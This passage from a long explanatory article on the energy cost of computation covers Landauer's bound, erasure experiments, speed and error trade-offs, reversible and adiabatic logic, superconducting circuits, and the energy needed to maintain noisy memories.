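For other operations, the logarithmic energy requirement applies to every input that is not restored by doing the operation twice. The NOT gate, which flips a bit, and the Fredkin gate, which swaps two bits if a third is 1 and can be used to build any computation, are exempt because each is its own inverse. A NAND gate, the standard building block of digital logic, is subject to the requirement whenever it changes its output bit. An operation that turns A into B, B into C and C into A loses no information,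 so Landauer's principle sets no minimum for it, but under time-symmetric control it still requires about kT ln(1/ε) of energy every time.

In *Refining Landauer's Stack* (2020), Wimsatt, Boyd and colleagues checked the bound for erasure by simulating a particle in a double well. They tried 735 procedures with different masses, friction, speeds and tilts, and ran each one 100,000 times. None went below the bound, and many came close to it. They also point out that the procedure Landauer proposed in 1961 is symmetric in time, so it cannot reach his minimum while erasing reliably.

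A device can avoid the bound of Riechers and colleagues by lowering the barrier before tilting the well and raising the barrier before removing the tilt, as in the four steps above. The bound therefore covers only one class of devices, though that class may be very large. Riechers and colleagues argue that it includes present-day chips, because a symmetrical clock signal drives them. From a published error rate of 10⁻⁴ per billion hours and a 3-gigahertz clock, they calculate about 10⁻²⁶ errors per operation and a minimum of about 30 kT for nearly every operation.

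It is also unclear how little energy a machine can use to produce asymmetric controls. Riechers and colleagues suggest using parts with inertia, such as an oscillator. But molecular machines in water have almost no inertia, and those in cells work in steady chemical conditions, which are the same forwards and backwards in time. For one-way changes in such machines, the minimum energy dissipated again grows as ln(1/ε).

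### Why transistors lose the whole bit energy

Ordinary transistor logic dissipates far more energy than even the time-symmetric minimum. It stores a bit as charge on a small capacitance C, made up of a wire and the inputs of the next transistors. To write a 1, a transistor connects the capacitance to a supply at constant voltage V. A charge CV flows out of the supply, which delivers CV² of energy. Half of that, ½CV², is stored in the capacitance, and the other half heats the transistor. To write a 0, another transistor connects the capacitance to ground, and the stored energy becomes heat as well.

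Transistors with lower resistance move the charge faster, but the total energy lost is the same. As with the particle on the raised valley, the charge drops through a voltage difference and nothing recovers the energy. With a capacitance of a tenth of a femtofarad and a supply of 0.7 volts, the stored energy is 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules, or about 6,000 kT. If the supply voltage rose gradually along with the voltage on the capacitance, the loss would be inversely proportional to the time taken. This is one of the ideas behind computing without erasing.

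Published estimates of the gap to Landauer's minimum vary widely. Wimsatt and colleagues estimate that a single logic operation uses roughly a thousand times 66 kT. They give 66 kT as the time-symmetric minimum for a memory with one failure in 10²² writes, though their formula gives about 25 kT. Chattopadhyay, Misra and colleagues (2025) say in *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* that modern computers use a billion times kT ln 2, which is about 3 picojoules. That is too much for switching one small gate, so the figure probably covers a larger operation.

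### The price of speed

The four-step procedure reaches kT ln 2 only if it takes forever. Friction sets the cost of hurrying. Moving a particle a distance d in a time τ through a fluid with friction coefficient γ requires a force of about γd/τ, so the work lost to friction is

γd²/τ.

Doubling the time halves the loss. For a bead one micrometre in radius that crosses one micrometre of water in a second, the loss is about 4.6 kT. Only half of all erasures need the bead to cross, which brings the average to about 2.3 kT. In general, the work for erasing a bit in an overdamped system has the form

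W = kT(ln 2 + B/τ),

where B is a time comparable to how long the particle would take to diffuse from one valley to the other.

Bérut and colleagues measured this with their laser-trapped bead. They lowered the barrier to about 2.2 kT over one second, then moved the cell of water so that the flow pushed the bead towards the left-hand valley. The push grew steadily, for 40 seconds in the slowest runs, then stopped abruptly. They then raised the barrier again over one second. They repeated each version a few hundred times and calculated the heat from the drag force and the bead's path.

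In the versions they used for their fit, the push left the bead in the correct valley 95 to 99% of the time. The bead occasionally escaped while the barrier was rising, so the final success rate never went above about 95%. The average heat followed kT(ln 2 + B/τ) with B = 8.15 seconds, or about 1.5 kT for a ten-second push. When they fitted the heat for an infinitely slow push as a free parameter, they got 0.72 kT, close to the predicted 0.69 kT. The individual measurements were uncertain by 0.15 kT.

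Those averages include only the runs that succeeded. One slow version with a weak push also tests the formula for imperfect erasure. It succeeded about 80% of the time, and the minimum for that success rate is 0.19 kT. The average heat over all its runs was 0.26 kT, which is above that minimum but far below kT ln 2. The team did not measure the heat from moving the barrier, but simulations suggested that leaving it out changed the result by about a tenth of kT ln 2.

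Other groups have since come close to the minimum with nanomagnets, electrical circuits and single atoms. In *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*, Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014) replaced the laser wells with a feedback loop that pushed a particle as if it were in a double well, which let them shape the wells more freely.

A small lever in air meets much less friction than a bead in water. Using such a lever, Dago, Pereda and colleagues (2021), in *Information and thermodynamics: fast and precise approach to Landauer's bound*, came within 1% of kT ln 2 with erasures as short as a tenth of a second. Barros, Whitelam and colleagues (2026), in *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure*, studied how the work rises when erasure is faster. Their lever swung 1,090 times a second and settled in about 2 milliseconds, and the barrier was 12.5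 kT high. For slow erasures, the work again followed kT(ln 2 + B/τ), with B about 4 milliseconds, roughly 2,000 times less than for the bead.

Below 2 milliseconds the formula fails, because the lever cannot pass its heat to the air in time and warms up. Dago and Bellon (2021), in *Dynamics of information erasure and extension of Landauer's bound to fast processes*, had traced the extra work of fast erasure to this warming, whereas in overdamped systems it comes from friction. If no heat escapes, squeezing two valleys into one doubles the lever's temperature and takes kT of work instead of kT ln 2. Errors are also more common when the lever is warm. A simple procedure with steady ramps soon failed in more than one run in ten.

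Barros and colleagues found better controls by training a neural network on a simulation of the lever. These controls failed in 0.1% to 1% of the same fast erasures. *Learning efficient erasure protocols for an underdamped memory* (2024) had already introduced the method, which cut the work to a quarter for an erasure lasting a single swing. The work required by the learned controls also grew more slowly with speed than the formula for slow erasures predicts. However, Dago, Ciliberto and Bellon (2023), in *Reliability and operation cost of underdamped memories during cyclic erasures*, found that a low-friction memory stays warm long after a fast erasure, which makes the next one harder.

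These experiments confirm the minimum dissipation and show that faster operation dissipates more, but a few thousand runs are too few to measure an error rate much below one in a thousand. The claim that an error rate of 10⁻¹⁵ is possible while dissipating little more than kT ln 2 comes from theory.

### Time, energy and error together

Speed and accuracy also constrain each other. Van Vu and Saito (2024), in *Time-Cost-Error Trade-Off Relation in Thermodynamics*, proved a limit for systems that jump at random between a set number of states. If p(0) is the probability of being in a wrong state at the start and p(τ) the probability at time τ, then

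p(τ) ≥ p(0) exp(−Cτ).

The cost C is the fastest rate at which the system can leave a wrong state for a right one, multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1 that rises with the entropy produced per jump, so it is not simply an amount of heat. For a bit that starts out random, an error of 10⁻¹⁵ requires Cτ to be at least 34, where τ is the time erasure takes. If the fastest rate is 10¹² per second, erasure must take at least 34 picoseconds, however much energy it uses. If each jump produces only 0.005 k of entropy, the factor is about 0.1 and the minimum rises to about 350 picoseconds.

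An engineer can therefore reduce the error by waiting longer, and need not always spend more energy. Eliminating the error entirely would take infinite time or infinite thermodynamic cost. Van Vu and Saito connect this result with the third law of thermodynamics, under which nothing can reach absolute zero. They note that one way around the limit is to remove states that the system could occupy. For example, sliding a wall across a box confines the particle inside to one half.

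They also treat a quantum system coupled to a finite reservoir, and find that the heat grows without limit as the error goes to zero. The extra term in their formula contains a factor that shrinks towards zero as the reservoir gets larger, so a large enough reservoir makes the term negligible at any given error rate above zero. The result therefore need not contradict the claim that perfect erasure releases only kT ln 2 of heat.

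### Erasing bits that are not random

The four-step procedure is ideal for a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If the bits are instead 0 nine times out of ten, each has an entropy of only 0.33 k, so erasing it must release at least 0.33 kT of heat. But the particle spreads evenly over both valleys as soon as the barrier comes down, and the procedure still releases 0.69 kT. The difference of 0.37 kT is dissipation, and doing the steps more slowly does not reduce it.

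David Wolpert and his colleagues call this the mismatch cost. Every fixed physical process has some distribution of inputs, q, for which it produces the least entropy. If the actual distribution is p, the process produces additional entropy, in units of k, of

D(p‖q) − D(p′‖q′).

Here D is the relative entropy, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, and p′ and q′ are the distributions that the process turns p and q into. A perfect eraser turns every distribution into the same one, so the second term is zero and all of D(p‖q) is lost.

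This loss is hard to avoid in a clocked computer because a process can be ideal for only one distribution. A designer who knew the statistics of the data could adjust the process to them. For example, if the right-hand valley of the double well started at a height that matched the 9-to-1 odds, lowering the barrier would lose nothing.

Estimating the mismatch cost takes less detailed knowledge of the hardware than estimating total dissipation. *Thermodynamic characterization of message-passing* (2026) calculates this cost for decoders, the programs that correct errors in transmitted data, from the way their states change. The result is a lower bound on the decoders' entropy production. It leaves out everything else a real chip dissipates, so the actual heat may be far higher.

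### Computers that use the noise

Thermodynamic computing hardware uses thermal motion for part of the calculation, so it doesn't need an energy barrier of tens of kT to protect every bit from errors. To invert a matrix, for example, an engineer can couple several particles, or electrical circuits that obey the same equations, with spring-like forces whose strengths are the entries of the matrix. Thermal motion then makes their positions fluctuate, with correlations proportional to the entries of the inverse. In 2025 the company Normal Computing reported a prototype with eight coupled circuits.

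Rolandi, Abiuso and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Time-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Thermodynamic Computing*, worked out what such a machine must dissipate. It first drives the system from a starting distribution to the one that encodes the answer, and then takes samples. A longer sampling time gives a smaller error. They define a quality 𝒬, which is the smallest squared error possible in the total time τ divided by the actual squared error. It equals the fraction of the time spent on sampling. Their energy-delay-deficiency bound is

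W_diss × τ × (1 − 𝒬) ≥ a constant.

The constant depends on friction and on how far the probability has to move between the two distributions, much like γd² for the single bead. If the total time is fixed, raising the share spent sampling from 90% to 99% cuts the driving time by a factor of ten, which multiplies the minimum dissipation by ten.

The best way to drive the system depends on the final distribution, which is the answer the machine is supposed to find, so Rolandi and colleagues simulated simpler methods on random ten-by-ten matrices. Switching the forces on all at once dissipates the same energy however long the machine then waits. Changing them at a steady rate brought the dissipation within about a factor of two of the bound for slow driving, and another simple schedule brought it closer.

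The bound assumes that motion is overdamped and that sampling requires no work. Real sensors use energy, as the clock experiment by Wadhia and colleagues showed, and so do the control electronics. Designs also differ in where they lose energy. *The Thermodynamic Cost of Computing with Heat* (2026) analyses artificial neurons that run on heat flows and finds that networks of them should be wide and shallow, because dissipation builds up across many layers.

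## Computing without erasing

Landauer's principle sets a minimum amount of heat only for steps that lose information, so it does not apply to a computer that loses none. In 1973 the physicist Charles Bennett showed that such a computer, called reversible, could carry out any computation an ordinary one can. It needs extra steps and memory, and it still loses energy to friction and leakage. So far, engineers have built only small test circuits with reversible logic.

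### A gate that keeps its inputs

A logic gate is reversible if each possible output comes from exactly one input. The AND gate is not reversible, because an output of 0 could have come from 00, 01 or 10. With random inputs, the entropy falls from 2 bits to 0.81 bits, so discarding the inputs must release at least 0.82 kT of heat.

The Toffoli gate does the same job without losing anything. It takes three bits, leaves the first two alone and flips the third if the first two are both 1:

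(a, b, c) → (a, b, c ⊕ ab)

Here ⊕ is addition without carrying, so 1 ⊕ 1 = 0. If c starts as 0, it ends as a AND b. If it starts as 1, it ends as a NAND b, and NAND gates are enough to build any logic circuit. Using the gate twice flips c twice or not at all, which restores the original bits. Because the gate is its own inverse, the higher minimum that Riechers and colleagues proved for time-symmetric controls also doesn't apply to it.

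Each reversible AND needs a fresh 0 to hold its answer and keeps its inputs, so a long computation fills the memory with intermediate results. Erasing them would release the heat that the gates avoided releasing.

### Compute, copy, uncompute

Bennett's solution was to run the computation, copy the answer, and then reverse every step except the copying. Works in Progress compares this to a hiker who retraces their steps and removes all evidence of their passage. The table shows the scheme computing a AND b AND c when all three are 1, using two scratch bits, w and r.

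| Step | a, b, c | w | r | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Toffoli gate on a, b and w | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Toffoli gate on w, c and r | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Copy r to the answer | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Toffoli gate on w, c and r again | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Toffoli gate on a, b and w again | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Copying loses no information because the answer bit was certain to be 0 beforehand. At the end both scratch bits are 0 again, ready for the next computation. (A circuit this small could write its result straight into the answer bit and skip r, but the full scheme works for any program.)

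In this form the scheme roughly doubles the number of steps. Memory is the bigger problem, since it has to hold a record of every step until the computer starts running backwards. In 1989 Bennett published a remedy that divides the computation into segments and saves a snapshot at the end of each. To advance by two segments, the computer runs the first, runs the second, and then undoes the first to free its snapshot, so two segments of progress take three runs. The same method works on blocks of segments, and on blocks of those blocks. A computation of 1,024 segments then takes 3¹⁰ = 59,049 runs, about 58 times as many as going straight through, but it never stores more than 11 snapshots at once.

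For a computation of length T, the number of steps grows as T^1.58 and the number of snapshots grows as the logarithm of T. Larger groups of segments bring the exponent closer to 1 but need more snapshots. Grochow and Wolpert, in *Beyond Number of Bit Erasures*, list more than a dozen later papers on such trade-offs. In one of these, Lange, McKenzie and Tapp showed in 2000 that a reversible machine needs essentially no extra memory if it can take exponentially more time.

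Extra steps use energy too, so a fully reversible program may not be the most efficient one. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank* (2020), Frank, who has worked on reversible computers since the 1990s, said that some tasks, such as simulating a reversible physical system, have no substantial overhead. For others, he said, designers will have to look for a level of reversibility at which the savings exceed the overhead.

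### Disposing of unwanted data

Bennett's scheme leaves the input in memory along with the answer. Keeping only the answer requires erasing any information about the input that the answer does not determine. In the late 1980s Wojciech Zurek proposed a minimum amount of heat that this erasure must release in a single computation, whereas Landauer's principle concerns an average over many possible inputs. Kolchinsky derived a more general version of Zurek's bound from the basic equations of mechanics in *Generalized Zurek's bound* (2023).

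Call the input x and the output y. The bound uses K(x|y), the length in bits of the shortest computer program that can reconstruct x from y. For a typical shuffled deck of cards that a machine sorts, K(x|y) is about 226 bits, because the sorted deck holds no trace of the earlier order. Kolchinsky's simpler form of the bound is

Q/(kT ln 2) + log₂(1/p) + K(protocol) + constant ≥ K(x|y).

Q is the heat released, p is the probability that the machine turns x into y, and K(protocol) is the length of the shortest description of the machine and its controls. The constant depends only on the programming language. A machine can therefore meet the bound K(x|y) through heat, noise or a complicated protocol. A simple procedure that reliably sorts the deck meets nearly all of it through heat, about 156 kT.

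Kolchinsky works through four ways of trying to turn n random bits into zeros:

- Ordinary slow erasure releases n kT ln 2 of heat.
- Letting the bits randomise themselves releases no heat, but the chance that they all come out as zeros is only 1 in 2ⁿ.
- A machine built to swap this one string with a row of zeros needs neither heat nor luck, but its design has to contain the whole string.
- A machine built around the string can even absorb n kT ln 2 of heat while it randomises the bits. It then pays in both noise and complexity.

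The last three don't help a general-purpose computer much, which leaves heat. The computer's controls are the same for every input, so their complexity becomes negligible as the data grows, and its users want reliable answers. But when the output includes the input, as in Bennett's scheme, K(x|y) is close to zero and so is the minimum. The proof assumes that a program could calculate the behaviour of the controls and surroundings to any precision, and no known real system violates this assumption.

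Compressing data before erasing it reduces the heat released, because fewer bits are left to erase. *Reversibility and Adiabatic Computation* proves that for certain strings a longer running time exponentially reduces the number of bits erased, but the time needed can exceed any limit that a computer could calculate.

### Friction, leakage and the clock

Even a computer that erases nothing has to move charge around. An adiabatic circuit avoids most of the ½CV² that ordinary transistor logic loses in charging a capacitance C to a voltage V. Its supply voltage rises gradually over a time τ, and most of the energy returns to the supply when the voltage falls again. Thornton (2026), in *RENESIS*, gives the loss as

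E = (RC/τ)CV² + a fixed residue + Pτ,

where R is the resistance of the path and P is the power that leaks through transistors that are supposed to be off. The first term is the electrical version of friction. The residue arises partly because a transistor does not conduct until its voltage passes a threshold.

Leakage limits how much slowing down can help. As the ramp time τ increases, the loss from friction falls and the loss from leakage rises. Their total is smallest when they are equal, at 2CV√(RP). An ordinary circuit with a capacitance C of 0.1 femtofarads and a voltage V of 0.7 volts loses about 6,000 kT. With an illustrative resistance R of 10 kilohms and leakage power P of one nanowatt, the best ramp lasts 0.2 nanoseconds and loses about 107 kT. Cutting leakage a hundredfold would make the best ramp ten times slower and reduce the loss to a tenth.

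Adiabatic circuits also give engineers a reason to avoid erasure that is largely separate from kT ln 2. Returning charge to the supply requires a conducting path, and the correct path depends on the bit's value. Once a gate has erased that value, the path no longer exists, and the circuit has to dump the charge, losing about CV² of energy. Thornton estimates this loss at roughly a million times kT ln 2 for conventional chips. By this argument, reversible logic becomes useful long before chips approach Landauer's limit.

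The rising and falling supply also serves as the clock, and generating it takes energy. A good generator moves energy back and forth between the chip's capacitance and an inductor, a coil or wire that stores energy in a current. Thornton's figures leave out the generator's losses, which can cancel the savings.

### Many slow processors

A slow computer is of little use if it misses its deadline. Konopik, Korten and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental energy cost of finite-time parallelizable computing*, worked out what a deadline does to energy use. They assume that an operation lasting a time τ takes kT ln 2 + a/τ of work, where a measures the friction of the hardware, and that a computer has to finish N operations within a time t. A serial machine can give each operation only t/N, so its energy per operation is

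kT ln 2 + aN/t.

A parallel machine with one processor per operation can spend the whole time t on each, so its energy per operation is

kT ln 2 + a/t,

however large the problem. With a fixed amount of power, the largest problem a serial machine can solve on time grows only as the square root of the power, while for the parallel machine it grows in direct proportion.

Konopik and colleagues estimate a at 2.3 kT times one second from the energy use of an Intel Xeon Phi processor. For a billion operations in a second, that gives 2.3 billion kT per operation on the serial machine and 3 kT on the parallel one. But the parallel figure is extrapolated from a measurement at one speed to a speed a billion times slower. Ordinary transistors would not follow the formula that far, because their switching energy, ½CV², does not shrink as they slow down. Other hardware has less friction, and the lowest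 a that Konopik and colleagues know of, from a molecular magnet near 1 kelvin, is about a billion times smaller.

Programs that are only partly parallel lose much of the benefit. If 1% of the billion operations have to run one after another, their formula gives about 230,000 kT per operation, which is still 10,000 times less than the serial machine uses. Coordinating the processors also takes extra operations. The parallel machine keeps its advantage on large problems if the number of extra operations grows more slowly than the 3/2 power of the number of processors.

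In a reversible machine, the kT ln 2 term disappears and only friction is left. At high clock speeds this saves almost nothing, because friction is far larger than kT ln 2. Reversible machines save energy by running slowly on more hardware. Doubling the number of processors and halving their speed does the same work with half the energy, until leakage becomes the main loss.

### Chips that recycle their charge

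In *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic*, DeBenedictis (2026) counts about a dozen research programmes that have made adiabatic test chips from ordinary transistors. Many of the chips worked as expected, but none led to a commercial product.

The best-known recent attempt is Ice River, a test chip from the London startup Vaire Computing. Its energy-recycling power supply is on the chip itself, whereas most earlier designs used inductors outside the chip, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* reports that the chip ran at 500 megahertz, with an energy-recovery factor of 1.77 for a simple array of capacitors and 1.41 for an adder. If the factor is the energy used without recycling divided by the energy used with it, the savings were about 44% and 29%. Kahn (2025) reported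 in *Fortune* in May 2025 that the technology might halve the electricity needed for many computations, but nobody outside the company had verified the results at the time.

These savings are modest compared with the technology's theoretical gains, which reach a factor of 4,000 by one estimate reported by FirstPrinciples. Vaire's chief technology officer, Hannah Earley, told eeNews Europe that the team had put most of its effort into the resonator and kept the logic simple and unoptimised. A second chip was to focus on the logic. Vaire planned to have a commercially competitive chip by 2027 or 2028.

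DeBenedictis blames the inductors for the lack of progress. He calculates that on a 100-watt chip of one square centimetre running at 1 gigahertz, copper inductors would limit the saving to a factor of about 6 or 13, depending on their shape, even if nothing else lost energy. Superconducting inductors that store energy in the motion of the charge carriers could remove this limit. One or two layers would be enough for the cold electronics that control quantum computers, but a high-end AI chip such as Nvidia's B200 would need hundreds. The limit he calculates is an engineering estimate that depends on clock speed and materials.

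### Superconducting logic

A superconducting circuit called the adiabatic quantum flux parametron has the lowest energy per operation. It stores a bit in the direction of a current, and an alternating current serves as both power supply and clock. As the clock current rises, it creates a barrier that splits a single energy valley into two. A small input current tips the circuit towards one of them before the barrier forms, as in the efficient way of setting a bit in a double well.

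*Ballistic reversible gates matched to bit storage (2018)* describes a measurement of 10⁻²⁰ joules per switch with a 5-gigahertz clock. eeNews Europe reports a later figure of 1.4 × 10⁻²¹ joules for each junction, the basic switching element, in an article on MANA, a 4-bit microprocessor built from these circuits. MANA ran programs at only 100 kilohertz, although separate processing units worked at up to 2.5 gigahertz. Its designers estimate that this type of logic is about 80 times more efficient than the best semiconductor chips, including the energy for cooling.

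MANA's gates are not reversible, and some of their loss comes from erasing information inefficiently. When one input of a three-way majority gate differs from the other two, the gate pushes back on the circuit that supplied it, leaving that circuit in the higher of its two energy valleys, from which it later drops. Herr (2025), in *Landauer-Limited Dissipation in Quantum-Flux-Parametron Logic*, proposes copying the inputs and sending the copies to a gate that erases them gently. In Herr's model, ideal devices would release only kT ln 2 per erasure. With realistic manufacturing flaws, they would release about 4.5 kT, and even the worst device on a chip of a billion would make about one error in 10³¹ operations. The design is a practical way to keep the bit energy large and the loss small, but nobody has built the chip.

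| Circuit | Temperature | Energy per operation | In units of kT | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor gate, 0.1 fF at 0.7 V | 300 K | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ J | 6,000 | Worked example |
| Xeon Phi, per bit of a 32-bit operation | 330 K | 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ J | 3 billion | Measured (Konopik and colleagues) |
| Flux parametron, one switch | 4 K | 10⁻²⁰ J | 180 | Measured (*Ballistic reversible gates matched to bit storage*) |
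| Flux parametron, one junction | 4.2 K | 1.4 × 10⁻²¹ J | 24 | Reported for the hardware (eeNews Europe) |
| Flux parametron, gentle erasure with flaws | 4.2 K | 2.6 × 10⁻²² J | 4.5 | Model (Herr) |

The Xeon figure covers everything the processor does to carry out an instruction, so it is not directly comparable to the figure for a single gate. The column in units of kT accounts for ideal cooling. A perfect refrigerator that moves heat from 4.2 to 300 kelvin multiplies the energy dissipated by 300/4.2, which is also the ratio between the two values of kT. A loss of 24 kT at 4.2 kelvin therefore becomes a loss of at least 24 kT at 300 kelvin. Cooling a computer does not avoid Landauer's limit, and real refrigerators are much less efficient than perfect ones.

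Reversible circuits can dissipate less than Landauer's limit of kT ln 2 per operation. Takeuchi, Yamanashi and Yoshikawa (2017), in *Reversibility and energy dissipation in adiabatic superconductor logic*, calculated that a reversible gate made of flux parametrons would do so if it ran slowly enough. *Demonstration of Superconductor Shift Registers with Energy Dissipation Below Landauer's Thermodynamic Limit* (2025) reports dissipation below the limit in hardware. A shift register only passes bits along a line, so this result does not contradict Landauer, but a computer has to do much more than that.

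Another approach uses inertia to reduce the loss of speed. Tang, Ray and Crutchfield (2026), in *Momentum-Driven Reversible Logic Accelerates Efficient Irreversible Universal Computation*, simulated two versions of a superconducting NAND gate. In one, the circuit settled at each stage, and in the other, momentum carried it from one valley to another. The second version was faster and more accurate, and used no more energy. Both typically used ten to a hundred times the minimum energy, which is 0.35 kT for a NAND gate that also keeps one of its inputs.

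### The case against, and Frank's reply

Sceptics have practical objections. Most adiabatic designs carry each signal on a pair of wires, which Thornton says roughly doubles the number of devices, and reversible logic needs more space for scratch bits. Reducing energy use also reduces speed by about the same proportion. Thornton, who favours the technology, thinks it unlikely to suit general-purpose processors and recommends it for repetitive calculations that keep the hardware busy. Programmers cannot simply overwrite a variable, and engineers still lay out most adiabatic circuits by hand. Size is also a problem for superconducting versions. *RIVERPlace (2026)* notes that the extra cells needed to make a design work often outnumber the rest, and Herr estimates that his design would do about 1,000 times less computation per unit of chip area than conventional superconducting logic.

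In *'More like a pendulum than a hammer'*, TechRadar doubts that a saving of around 30% will persuade the companies that run the largest data centres to invest.

Frank replies that the field has had little chance to develop. In 2020 he estimated that it had received tens of millions of dollars over several decades, compared with trillions for conventional computing. In slides for Sandia National Laboratories, then his employer, he argued that researchers had already removed many of the apparent barriers and that the rest were difficult but not insurmountable. In *Reversible Computing*, Frank (2021) went further and called reversible computing the only future for general digital computing. He has also said that the change may take decades even after researchers solve the fundamental problems. Frank now works for Vaire, so he has a stake in the outcome.

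The shortage of money is probably only part of the explanation. DeBenedictis describes funders repeatedly paying for test chips that reached the same milestone and went no further, which suggests that a specific obstacle went unsolved. Reversible machines also have to remove the errors that build up as they run, which requires erasing information.

The physical-law bound applies to losing information, so it covers a reversible machine only when the machine finally discards data. A minimum of kT ln 2 per operation is a device-class bound for machines that discard about a bit per operation, and none of these objections makes it a law of physics. It is unclear what minimum would apply to reversible machines, because nobody has established the least energy an operation must lose at a given speed. In 2020, Frank knew of no fundamental limit but thought there might be one.

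## Storing and computing with noisy parts

Thermal noise, leakage and manufacturing flaws flip bits in both reversible and ordinary computers. An engineer can keep errors rare by putting each bit behind a high energy barrier, or let errors happen and repair them. Maintaining a barrier takes no energy, while repair uses energy for as long as the data has to last.

### Barriers and repairs

A bit held in place by an energy barrier is a passive memory. Thermal noise typically gives a small magnetic bit around a billion chances per second to cross its barrier. At that rate, a 40 kT barrier holds the bit for an average of about seven years, and a 60 kT barrier for an average of 3.6 billion years.

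Large memories need somewhat higher barriers because they contain more bits that can fail. A barrier of about 45 kT gives a 99% chance of keeping one bit for ten years, while keeping every bit of a gigabyte for that long with the same chance takes about 68 kT. *Thermodynamic limits of information storage under persistent noise* (Tanabe, 2026) notes that the entropy a passive memory produces does not have to grow with time. If M bits start in their lowest-energy state, they can produce at most M ln 2 of entropy (in units of k), however long the memory lasts.

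Barriers do not stop every error. Electrons can tunnel through them, cosmic rays can flip bits, and designers sometimes accept lower barriers to gain speed or density. The main memory of most computers is active memory, in which a circuit reads and rewrites each bit many times a second because the small charge that stores it soon leaks away.

Gács (1986) studied computers in which every component can fail at any moment. Information stored in such a machine decays unless something maintains it. Because all of the memory decays at once, a single processor cycling through a large memory would reach parts of it too late, so the machine has to be massively parallel.

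### How much a repaired memory can hold

Engineers have known how to build reliable memories from unreliable parts since at least 1968, when *Reliable Information Storage in Memories Designed from Unreliable Components* was published. That work dealt with how much information a memory could keep, and Tanabe extended it to include energy.

In Tanabe's model, M physical bits store a message of K bits, so the density is R = K/M. Noise flips each bit at an average rate λ, equally in both directions, and cannot be switched off. A repair mechanism can flip bits back one at a time, at a rate of at most r per bit. It can use the state of the whole memory, but it has no separate copy of the message.

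The result depends on ρ = r/λ, the ratio of the repair rate to the noise rate. Consider a single bit, and suppose for a moment that the mechanism knows its correct value. The bit goes wrong at a rate λ and comes right at a rate λ + r, since noise sometimes undoes its own damage. It is therefore wrong for a fraction 1/(2 + ρ) of the time. Claude Shannon had worked out in 1948 how much information can pass through a channel that flips each bit with a given probability. Tanabe proves that Shannon's formula also gives the highest density at which a large memory can keep its message:

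R* = 1 − h₂(1/(2 + ρ))

Here h₂ is the binary entropy in bits, h₂(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q). If repair is ten times as fast as noise, the capacity is 0.586, so each stored bit needs about 1.7 physical bits. If repair is a hundred times as fast, the capacity is 0.92. Reaching these capacities requires an error-correcting code, which allows only certain patterns of bits, called codewords, so that the right codeword can still be identified when a few bits are wrong. Without a code, keeping a million bits all correct 99% of the time would require repair about 100 million times as fast as the noise.

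The minimum dissipation follows from balancing two flows. Suppose a fraction q of the bits is wrong. Noise spoils good bits faster than it fixes bad ones, at a net rate of λ(1 − 2q) per bit, and repair has to match this. Let b be the rate at which the repair mechanism runs backwards and spoils a good bit. By local detailed balance, each repair produces ln(r/b) of entropy. The flows balance when rq − b(1 − q) = λ(1 − 2q), which fixes b. In the average time between noise flips, 1/λ, each physical bit then produces

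(1 − 2q) ln[ρ(1 − q)/((ρ + 2)q − 1)]

of entropy. To keep this as low as possible, the memory should tolerate as many wrong bits as the code can handle, which is the q for which h₂(q) = 1 − R. At a density of one half, q is 11%. Tanabe's proof that no memory in the model can do better also covers correlated errors and repair rules that change over time.

| Repair rate ÷ noise rate (ρ) | Capacity | Minimum entropy per physical bit, at half density | The same per stored bit |
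|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.586 | 2.59 k | 5.19 k |
| 100 | 0.92 | 1.69 k | 3.38 k |
| Unlimited | 1 | 1.63 k | 3.26 k |

The entropy figures are for one interval of length 1/λ. Near capacity they grow without limit, because repair must run at full speed with no backward steps, but the growth is only logarithmic. At ρ = 10, getting ten times closer to capacity adds about 1.9 k per physical bit. Extra redundancy lowers the entropy per stored bit, but not below about 3 k at ρ = 10.

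Suppose a gigabyte of memory has no barriers and every bit flips a billion times a second. At ρ = 10 and half density, the minimum power for repair is about 0.17 watts at room temperature. Adding a barrier of 20 kT reduces the flips to about two per second for each bit and the minimum power to less than a billionth of a watt. Even a modest barrier, combined with repair, therefore makes the bound negligible.

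Tanabe's minimum leaves out the energy for writing the message, reading it at the end and, above all, running the decoder. The repair mechanism has to determine whether flipping a bit would bring the memory closer to a codeword, and the model doesn't count the energy this takes. Tanabe accepts that a chemical version might need a prohibitive number of separate reactions. Dividing the memory into independent blocks reduces the decoder's work, but what remains is still substantial. In one example, a memory of about a million bits has to last a million times 1/λ at ρ = 100. Blocks of 8,192 bits are enough at 27% more dissipation than the minimum, but getting within 8% of the minimum takes blocks of 131,072 bits.

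Keeping data intact over an interval is also harder than decoding it correctly at one moment. Tanabe calculated that a 40-bit code could correct the errors present at a given moment 99.92% of the time, but in simulations the code kept its message throughout an interval of 1/λ in only 69% of runs.

The bound applies only to memories with unavoidable, symmetric noise and a limited repair rate. It doesn't cover passive memories, and it doesn't necessarily cover main memory that a circuit refreshes, because the charge leaks predictably and the circuit can restore it before the bit becomes wrong.

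### Slow computers and decaying data

Active memory changes the case for running computers slowly. Friction falls as a computation takes longer, but the energy for maintaining its data rises. For a simple sequential computer, Tanabe adds the two and finds that the lower bound on total entropy production is smallest when the computation takes

√(1 + 2c/B)

times the shortest possible time. Here c is the highest rate at which the computer can take steps, and B is the rate at which maintaining the data produces entropy, in units of k. If B is half of c, the best time is 2.2 times the shortest. If B is a ten-thousandth of c, it is about 140 times the shortest.

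If a computer runs its steps one at a time and holds all its input until the end, doubling the size of the problem doubles both the amount of data and how long the data must be stored. Maintenance then produces four times as much entropy. A machine can avoid this by working in parallel, storing its data passively, or discarding data it no longer needs. Reversible programs are at a disadvantage because they keep intermediate results so they can undo them later. In Tanabe's model, switching off the repair and letting unwanted data decay produces a fixed amount of entropy, while continuing to store the data produces more in every further period.

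### Computing by majority vote

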